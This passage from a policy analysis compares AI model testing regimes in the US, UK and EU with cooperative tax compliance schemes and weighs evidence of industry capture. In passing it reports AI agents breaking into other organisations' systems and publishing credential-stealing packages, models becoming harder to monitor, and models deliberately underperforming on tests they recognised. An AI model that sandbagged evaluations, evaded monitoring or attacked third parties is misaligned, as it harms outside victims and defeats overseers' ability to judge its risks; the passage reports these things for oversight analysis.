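
The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not say what was in it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that even if things were unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among them.

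Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to what the public will get but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

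Open-weight models are exempt, which is odd if the aim is security, because only a test before release could stop a dangerous one from spreading. The exemption may have explanations other than industry pressure. The leading open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA, while a review might slow the American models that compete with them. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that Nvidia's staff attended the meetings, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argues for open models, had met Trump and the Commerce Secretary the week before.

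Even the companies involved seem to have an incomplete picture of the framework. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reported that they had sent edits to a draft but could not scan or photograph the final text, so they were relying largely on memory. They still did not know who would review their models. According to one source, the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling developers that they would know one when they were making it. The framework also had no procedure for reporting incidents to the public, although OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

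Critics who agree on little else objected to the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter regulation, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work (Fortune, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Semafor also reported worries in the industry that companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer, because they would not know what they were agreeing to.

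### The suit for the documents

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework and for information on its participants and legal basis. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) says that only one of the four agencies addressed the substance of the request. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

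The White House's science office then released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly all of the useful material was blacked out. Marcus learned little from the pages except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. The government did have to supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

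| Records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and commercial secrets |

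The government says in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the messages, because foreign spies would learn from them which organisations had early copies of, or access to, a model that is very good at hacking, and some of those organisations will have weaker security than the developer. The names also come from customer lists that the developers gave the government in confidence.

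The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The order made the hacking tests secret, but not the framework. The national security exemption covers only classified information, yet the official who spoke to reporters in August talked as if the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have been careless. The framework might also describe the secret tests, but then one would expect the government to black out those passages and release the rest. The government says it cannot usefully separate any part. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

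The government pointed to only one record on the scheme's legal basis, the draft order of 24 May, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Officials need little legal authority to accept a model that a company offers voluntarily. They would need much more to block its release, so their lawyers' view of what the scheme could do would be worth reading.

### The centre's reports and reporting lines

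The US centre was meanwhile publishing less. Officials reportedly ordered it in June to stop publishing evaluations of models. If they did, the order had exceptions, because the centre's assessments of Chinese models continued until September. In August, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. No answer has become public.

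In October, there were reports of a plan to move the centre's senior officials to the White House. On 8 November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which a White House office had asked those officials to report to it informally. Its account relies on two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and instead spoke of American leadership and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

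Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could help, because a small office without a permanent director might gain money and influence by being closer to the president. Both could happen. Political control is not new, since the centre has always answered to the president through the Commerce Secretary. But a formal chain of command identifies who is responsible for a decision, while an informal request to soften a report may leave no more of a record than HMRC's meeting with Goldman Sachs did.

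### Did industry capture the process?

Industry had plenty of chances to shape the framework. Executives lobbied the president in May, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft in the summer, while the public could not. The final version exempts open models and has no provision for public incident reports, and customers still cannot see it.

Industry influence grew more visible in September, when Trump asked leading AI companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and practise "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the pact at a White House dinner the week before. If this account is right, the head of a regulated company helped design its supervision, but a single anonymous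 source is weak evidence.

Influence alone does not amount to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, and several facts suggest that the government was not captured. A captured government would probably not have taken one of its leading developers' best models off the market at 90 minutes' notice, and it would have told the companies how the framework worked. The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, while Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly fought it, so either decision by Trump would have pleased part of the industry. Under Stigler's theory, leading developers might welcome a review that newcomers find hard to understand or join. But they would have to accept the review themselves, and nobody has shown that they sought this advantage.

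### Did it become a system of approval?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes almost the opposite argument, that a voluntary scheme became an approval system with unknown criteria. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, likewise told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The evidence on trusted partners is good. In July CNBC cited two unnamed people who said the administration was now deciding which organisations got early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers had previously decided this themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this account with the White House's statement that participation was voluntary. The government's own index has since given the anonymous account some support. It describes 28 records in which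 officials told AI labs which partners they had cleared. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the finished framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules.

The evidence on public releases is weaker. The June directive shows that the government could take a model off the market, and Protect Democracy says that OpenAI privately agreed later that month to limit its newest models to vetted partners. But Anthropic and OpenAI both put new models on general sale in September, and an outsider cannot tell from the launches whether the companies needed the government's permission or had simply finished a voluntary review.

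A formally voluntary scheme can be compulsory in practice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer expects to earn $100 million a month after launch. Waiting 30 days for a review would delay $100 million in earnings. If the developer thinks skipping the review carries a one in five chance of a directive that keeps the model off the market for six months, skipping it would cost $120 million on average. A single directive can therefore change every developer's choice without another order.

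### Capture or political control

Political control differs from capture, in which companies steer officials, because the people in office steer the testing for their own ends, such as rewarding allies, punishing critics or suppressing bad news. Both can harm the public, but keeping testers at a distance from companies does not stop a president who wants a particular result.

Some evidence suggests that the White House has treated companies unevenly. In May, according to press reports that Kahn relays, it stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to its Mythos model. It examined OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5 less closely, although tests by OpenAI and AISI had found that model almost as capable. On Protect Democracy's page about its suit, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating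 against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Either political hostility to Anthropic or honest caution about the first model of its kind would explain the difference.

The two kinds of influence can also work together. A company whose chief executive can telephone the president may not need to win over the testers at all, and a president who controls access to models has something to offer in return. Most of the known facts are consistent with either explanation:

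| Known or reported fact | If companies steered it | If the White House steered it | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review period fell from 90 days to 30 | Developers asked for faster launches | Trump wanted to stay ahead of China | Comments on the May draft |
| The framework exempts open models | Companies that profit from them asked for it | Officials wanted American rivals to China's open models | The companies' edits to the framework |
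| The centre publishes little about American models | Developers wanted weaknesses kept private | Officials wanted to control the news | Any instruction to stop publishing, and the requests behind it |
| Officials clear trusted partners | They accept whatever developers propose | They favour friends and exclude critics | The lists before and after clearance |

The last row shows most clearly what secrecy hides. Suppose a developer proposes 100 customers for early access. If officials clear 98, they are probably leaving the choice to the company, but if they clear 60, it matters who the other 40 are. Rejecting organisations with poor computer security would be sensible, while rejecting mostly competitors of the president's supporters would be favouritism. The government has withheld the messages, so outsiders do not know how many proposed customers officials cleared, or which ones. Each developer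 can compare the list it proposed with the list officials cleared, but it has little reason to complain in public because it will need their clearance again for its next model.

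## The European AI Office: cooperation backed by legal powers

The European Union also wants developers to cooperate, but it has backed this with a law. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, has had the power to demand information from developers, examine their models and fine them.

### Duties and powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

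These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until August 2026. For models that were already on sale, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, gave companies until December 2027 to comply with most rules on high-risk uses of AI. It did not change the August 2026 date for models, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

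| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wishes, when the information is not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Tell the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

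A developer also risks a fine if it refuses access for an evaluation or gives misleading answers. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million, or about 11 days' sales. Losing the European market would probably hurt it more. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools. But he told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer could say it had shut down the offending model and was using another.

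### The Code of Practice and "increased trust"

The Act is vague about how a developer should test a model or reduce its risks. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to the most advanced models. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code.

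According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about what they do. The Commission will focus on checking whether they follow the Code. Developers that don't sign must explain their own methods, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and may get more requests for information and model access. Under Article 101, the Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

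A tax authority offers a cooperative company much the same bargain, but it usually finds out more about the company first. The IRS screens applicants, Dutch officials profile a company before signing, and the ATO looks for evidence that the company paid the right tax. The Commission, by contrast, trusts developers before it has the evidence. A developer joins the Code when a senior executive signs a form and emails it to the Commission, and the developer can withdraw at any time. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders. The letter complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

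The Commission, however, offers less in return than the American tax programme, in which a company can get a letter accepting its tax return. The Code provides no such letter for a model, so the Office can still object later, and an official who has grown too close to a developer cannot give it binding approval. The Code's terms are also public and the same for everyone, whereas the agreements between the US centre and its developers are secret.

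The Commission announced some leniency in advance. If a signatory had not carried out all its commitments straight after signing, the Office would assume good faith and offer to help. This was reasonable in the summer of 2025, when developers had three weeks to read the Code before the duties began. But the Commission set no end date for this leniency, so a developer could still ask for more time years later.

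Parts of the safety chapter resemble a tax control framework. Under its Commitment 8, a developer must decide who oversees its risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that it works. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study the European Commission published in October, includes a detailed checklist for this. The checklist should spare the Office some of the trouble Dutch tax officials had in judging companies' controls, though a developer can assign these responsibilities well and still have a dangerous model.

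### Who signed

In September 2026 *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose models the US centre had tested, were not on the list either.

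The list has shrunk from the 26 initial signatories counted in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's page does not explain the drop, but the large companies that Euronews named were all still listed a year later.

Most leading Western developers accepted the Code. The threat of closer supervision for companies that did not sign presumably helped, as the model by De Simone and colleagues would predict. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

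### Did developers shape the Code?

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, accused the Commission of giving developers privileged access to the people drafting the Code. The drafters held separate workshops for developers, while most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings.

The Commission had announced these workshops when it set out the drafting process, reasoning that developers would be the ones applying the Code, and it promised the other participants minutes of them. It also stresses that 13 independent experts prepared the text, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the companies wrote the Code themselves, but a weaker one to the complaint about access. A developer that meets the drafters separately can respond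 to their doubts, while someone who sends in a comment may never learn what those doubts were.

Developers had better access, but access alone is not capture. Showing capture would require comparing the successive drafts and tracing the weaker passages to particular requests.

The final Code is stricter than the Act on at least one point. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a developer could argue that it need not report a hack that caused no physical damage. The Code also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Drafters controlled by the industry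 would be unlikely to have added this requirement. Meta's complaint that the Code went too far is also evidence against the idea that developers got what they wanted, although lobbying could still have weakened other passages.

Now that the Code is finished, signatories still discuss how to apply it consistently with the Office, in a taskforce that the Office chairs. Civil society instead has a seat on the Act's Advisory Forum, whose members in November elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. The Office briefs the Forum on enforcement, but this is much less than the full access that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for outside groups.

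### The first requests

The Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

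Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies, but she said that some developers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them. This is how cooperative compliance is meant to work, and it saves everyone time. It also means that the developers closest to the Office may leave the shortest formal record, and outsiders cannot check whether those developers told the Office as much as the others had to. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, described supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

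The Office became firmer after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers "to get their house in order" and mentioned the possibility of a recall (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it emerged that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about these incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, citing Euronews). By late November it had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

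The Commission does not appear to have gone beyond requests. The open letter in November urged it to follow them up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that it had not yet done so. It also does not seem to have published findings about any particular model. It has opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, which could be important, since the Goldman Sachs settlement became public largely because one HMRC lawyer spoke up.

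Staffing may explain some of the caution. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Two months later the AI safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times figure cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

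### Incidents nobody reported, and models nobody sells

OpenAI told the Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Soares writes that the Act required OpenAI to report it. LawAI is less sure because the Act defines a serious incident narrowly. The Commission's guidelines and the Code, which OpenAI had signed, both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither document binds a court.

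The Act's reach is also limited because it mainly covers models on the European market. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI thinks the Act still applied to the incident, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. A developer might not have to report an attack by internal models alone.

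This uncertainty matters even more for pre-deployment testing. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the Commission says developers' duties begin with a model's main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. LawAI mentions one reading under which a developer must comply from the start of development but the Office cannot enforce the duties until launch. If that reading is right, AISI, which has no statutory powers, may see a model weeks before the Office can require access to it.

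### Four months of enforcement

The October requests are the clearest sign that legal power has made a difference. When OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little, the Office could demand the rest and threaten a fine, whereas AISI and the US centre could only have asked again. The duty to report may also have prompted OpenAI to notify the Office about the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI also disclosed it publicly and might have told the Office anyway.

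The public has not yet learned much about the models themselves through the law. AISI has published far more test results, including some unflattering to developers. The Office may be gathering better information in private, but without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell whether it is patient, overstretched or lenient.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence of leniency because investigations take time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft Commission rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. It is also still unknown whether "increased trust" makes the Office more lenient towards signatories. Finding out would require comparing how often it questions, evaluates and penalises signatories and non-signatories after similar incidents, but it has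 not named the companies it questioned in August.

A legal power also doesn't guarantee that officials will feel free to use it. HMRC gave up interest that Goldman Sachs legally owed. The Commission wants AI investment in Europe, and the AI Office works on innovation as well as enforcement. According to the New York Times report, the Commission's leaders had still not decided in September whether to step up regulation, because they feared economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

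## How far the tax comparison holds

Of the four AI arrangements, only the European one rests on a legal duty and powers lawmakers created for the purpose. In this respect, the EU AI Office is closer to a tax authority than to AISI.

| | Duty on the company | Legal backstop | Firms | Who holds the information | What counts as success | Who may publish | Who checks the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
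| Britain (HMRC) | Pay the tax due | Full tax powers | About 700 in 2007 | Company; HMRC can demand it | The right tax, quickly | HMRC, without company details | National Audit Office, which can read the files |
| Netherlands | Pay the tax due | Full tax powers | 954 medium-sized in 2012, plus very large ones | Company; officials can demand it | Correct returns, though officials counted covenants | Tax authority, in anonymised summaries | Court of Audit |
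| United States (CAP) | Pay the tax due | Full tax powers | 161 or 178 in 2012 | Company; the IRS can demand it | A return agreed before filing | IRS, without company details | GAO and TIGTA |
| Australia (ATO) | Pay the tax due | Full tax powers | Top 100 and Top 1,000 | Company; the ATO can demand it | Evidence for over 90% of a company's tax | ATO, which must name companies and their tax | ANAO; former judges for settlements |
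| AISI | None | None | A handful | Developer | Weaknesses found and fixed; no pass mark | AISI, leaving out secrets | Parliament; no known review of test files |
| US centre | None | None | Five with agreements | Developer; officials know more about attackers | Weaknesses found and fixed; no pass mark | The centre, on undisclosed terms | Congress; no known review of test files |
| White House framework | None | None in the order; officials have used export controls once | Undisclosed | Developer; the NSA holds the secret tests | Undisclosed | White House, which has withheld the text | Courts, on requests for documents |
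| EU AI Office | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Demands, fines, market bans | 21 signed the whole Code | Developer; the Office can demand it | Compliance with the Act | Commission | EU courts |

In all eight cases the company knows more about its own affairs than the officials do, which is the main reason for comparing them.

### What a model can fail

A tax official can tell a company that it owes £10 million because a statute defines what is taxable, but no comparable rule sets how good a model may be at hacking before its developer should hold it back. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) called the nature of dangerous model properties "murky and contested" in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The White House framework presumably contains some threshold, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*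 that the government had not disclosed the metrics.

Large tax disputes are less clear-cut than this contrast implies. Nobody could be sure whether the British rules applied to Vodafone's subsidiary, or what Starbucks should have paid for roasting know-how. But Sir Andrew Park could still compare the British settlements with what HMRC could have expected to win in court. Someone reviewing a tester's view that a model was safe enough would usually have no comparable standard.

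An auditor could detect a softened report about as well as an overly lenient tax settlement, because the report can be checked against the test results. If testers broke a model's safeguards in nine attempts out of ten and then wrote that the safeguards "generally performed well", a reviewer with the logs could see the problem without referring to a statute. But the auditor would struggle to say whether the tester had accepted too much risk.

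Where no standard exists, companies can help choose one. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, mostly American. In 15 of them, the experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence. Agenda-setting includes promoting measures of safety or fairness that are poor proxies for the harms in question. Companies lobby over tax law too, but a parliament has to vote on the result.

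### Losing access

A company that stops cooperating with the IRS returns to ordinary audits, but a developer in a dispute with AISI can withhold its next model from testing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AISI's accountability as adequate but notes that developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time. Developers also control the terms of private testing, whether they invite outside evaluators or pay them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees, but tensions soon arose over publishing the findings.

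Tax powers are less useful than they seem if officials are reluctant to use them, as HMRC was with Goldman Sachs. A tester that loses early access can still examine a model after release, as the US centre did when it attacked ChatGPT Agent. But by then criminals can use the model too, and the tester can probably no longer examine the model's internals. The risk of losing access is probably the most damaging difference between the position of AISI and the US centre and that of tax authorities.

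Dependence on companies can have a benefit, though. *Regulatory capture and quality* models an industry that can spend money on two ways of winning over an official. One is pure persuasion, and the other also produces information that leads to better rules. The industry produces more of this information when it hopes to win the official over, so an official whom nobody can influence may know less. In the model, it is therefore not generally best for the public if officials are completely immune to capture. Anthropic's daily contact with government testers might be an example of this benefit, whatever the company's motive. But the benefit depends on the information being true, and a tester that cannot demand records has fewer ways to check.

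### A handful of developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. A tester that fell out with one of seven developers would lose the cooperation of 14 per cent of them, whereas HMRC would lose only 0.14 per cent if it fell out with one of its 700 large businesses. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists such concentration, along with rapid innovation and unequal information, among the conditions that make capture more likely. Having so few companies also rules out most statistical analysis. Even the Dutch audits covered too few companies to separate the effects of closely related features, so a study of seven developers could not do so either.

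Comparing the number of firms exaggerates the contrast between tax and AI, because a few large cases accounted for much of the tax at stake, and HMRC could not easily ignore a dispute with Vodafone. Having few firms to oversee also makes close supervision more feasible. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising seven developers would take 105 to 140 people. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect.

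### Harm without a price

Auditors could estimate the interest that HMRC gave up in the Goldman Sachs settlement, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a softened model evaluation. The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the evaluation was sound. If a report leaves out a flaw that creates a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack each year, there is still a 77 per cent chance (0.95 to the fifth power) that five years pass without one, in which case the tester's record will look excellent.

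Tax leniency is often invisible too. MPs knew exactly how much Google had agreed to pay but could not tell whether it was enough. AI testing is easier to check in one way, because a second team can repeat a test on the same model, whereas nobody can find out what a court would have decided if HMRC had not settled.

Tests can mislead even when repeated. Mehta cites experiments in which advanced models deliberately underperformed on tests they recognised. False accounts can also mislead a tax inspector, but their contents do not change in response to the inspection. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, AISI's own trends report documents abilities that exceed its evaluators' expertise.

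### Can a body without powers be captured?

On a strict reading of regulatory capture, a voluntary tester has nothing to capture. In Stigler's account, industries wanted the state's power to coerce, which AISI and the US centre do not have. Carpenter and Moss define capture as turning *regulation* away from the public interest, and AISI says that it is not a regulator.

In a letter of 1892, Richard Olney wrote about a commission that the courts had already weakened, and he thought it was valuable to the railways partly because it was weak. In his view, it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and it helped to protect the railways from harsher laws. This was only a prediction, but it explains why an industry might want a friendly supervisor with hardly any power.

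A voluntary tester controls several things that developers care about. It decides which findings to publish, and its name can reassure customers when a developer mentions the tests in a system card, the developer's report on how it examined a model. It may also help write standards, as AISI has begun to do with its best-practice guidance. Above all, ministers and officials learn from it how dangerous the models are. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing uncertainty about these risks is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. If they are right, a company that could steer the tester's findings would control much of what matters in regulation, and might persuade a government that it needed no stronger law.

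Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book, think that industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. They define capture as strong when a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the damage done by capture, fall below a chosen cutoff, which can be zero. The public would then be better off without the regulation.

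Testing can benefit the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites safety problems that developers fixed before release after British and American testing. Suppose a tester costs £10 million a year and prompts repairs worth £30 million to the public, a net gain of £20 million. Suppose its mild reports also persuade banks and hospitals to trust models they would otherwise have restricted. If this does more than £20 million of harm a year, the public would be better off without the tester, and capture is strong. A tax authority that collects billions could be far more lenient before the public would be better off without it. So a body without powers can be captured, and because its benefits may be modest, false reassurance could outweigh them fairly quickly.

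### The AI cases against the standard of proof

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think American AI policy was captured. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that shut out competitors. None suggested companies were trying to shape the structure of oversight. The interviews took place before the US centre signed its first agreements, and two years before executives reportedly lobbied Trump over the testing order.

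Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much gloomier in a more recent study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They sorted the ways companies influence AI policy into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. But they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their count depends on what journalists choose to cover, and one lobbying campaign may appear in several articles. The study is useful as a list of places to look for capture, but it falls well short of what Carpenter and Moss require.

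Their standard starts with an account of the public interest. For AI testing, that account might be that people at risk should learn of serious weaknesses in time to act, unless publication would mainly help attackers. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, but preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, so this account is a reasonable place to start.

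| | Public interest set out | Policy moved towards industry | Industry acted and plausibly caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Suggested: the aim is widely shared, but no law sets it | Missing: AISI has kept publishing findings that are awkward for developers | Missing: Anthropic withheld a model, but no evidence links this to a softer report |
| US centre | Suggested, as for AISI | Suggested: reports on American models stopped after 2024 | Missing: developers benefited, but no known request from them explains the change |
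| White House framework | Suggested: the order aims at security, but the criteria are secret | Suggested: a shorter review and an exemption for open models | Suggested: executives reportedly lobbied, but Trump had reasons of his own |
| EU AI Office | Shown: the Act sets out developers' duties | Suggested: critics say the Code grew weaker, though it is stricter than the Act on hacking | Suggested: developers had better access to the drafters, but its effect is unproven |

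None of the four meets the standard, and AISI is furthest from it. The EU AI Office comes closest on paper, because the Act sets out what developers owe the public and there is some evidence for the other two elements. For the White House framework, there is also some evidence for every element, but much of it comes from anonymous sources.

The US centre is the hardest to judge. It has gone silent about American models, which suits the developers. But Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine safety in which political appointees affected enforcement in addition to anything the industry did. They also discuss the agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling, where some of the pressure to favour industry came from voters and from legislators who had given the agency conflicting aims. Political pressure could likewise have led to the centre's silence without any developer asking for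 it.

Birhane and colleagues write that Europe's Code of Practice was diluted at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. This charge is more specific than the complaint about separate workshops, and readers can check it by comparing successive drafts. Proving capture would also require linking the changes to developers' requests and showing that the drafters did not make them for independent reasons.

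Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may make them miss some real capture. The risk is greatest where records are secret, because intent usually shows up in emails, edits and notes of meetings. In Britain, Osita Mba's disclosures and the auditors' right to read HMRC's files brought such records to light. No comparable insider or auditor has described the AI cases, so there is too little evidence to tell whether capture occurred. But retired judges who read the tax files in Britain and Australia mostly found the settlements reasonable, so it would be rash to assume that the AI files contain anything worse.

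## Which safeguards worked, and which AI testing has

Nobody has shown conclusively that any of the tax safeguards made large companies pay more. Several did change how officials worked, and some let outsiders find out whether officials had been lenient. Ranked by how firmly the tax evidence shows that they had any effect, they come out roughly like this:

| Safeguard | Tax evidence | AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
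|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside auditor who can read the files | Changed procedure | No known review of test files | No known review of test files | No known review of test files |
| 2. Measured outcomes | May have changed outcomes in Australia | Partly: it retests repaired safeguards | Little beyond a count of evaluations | None published |
| 3. Independent review of individual cases | Informed the public; untested as a deterrent | Partly: outsiders review test plans | None known | Courts, if a developer sues |
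| 4. Separating contact from decisions | Changed procedure only | Not known | No: it tests developers and is their contact | No: it advises signatories and checks them |
| 5. Publication | Changed procedure only | Some results | Only Chinese models since 2025 | No findings yet |
| 6. Limits on using information and changing sides | Failed in the PwC affair; newer rules untested | General staff rules | General staff rules | General staff rules |

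### How each would work for a model

The tax programmes allow a rough comparison of reviews with and without access to confidential files. Auditors in Britain, the United States and Australia could read the files and found gaps that outsiders had not known about. The authorities then changed rules or agreed to keep better records. The Dutch committee could not read the files, so it could not say whether officials had forgiven old debts to get companies to sign covenants.

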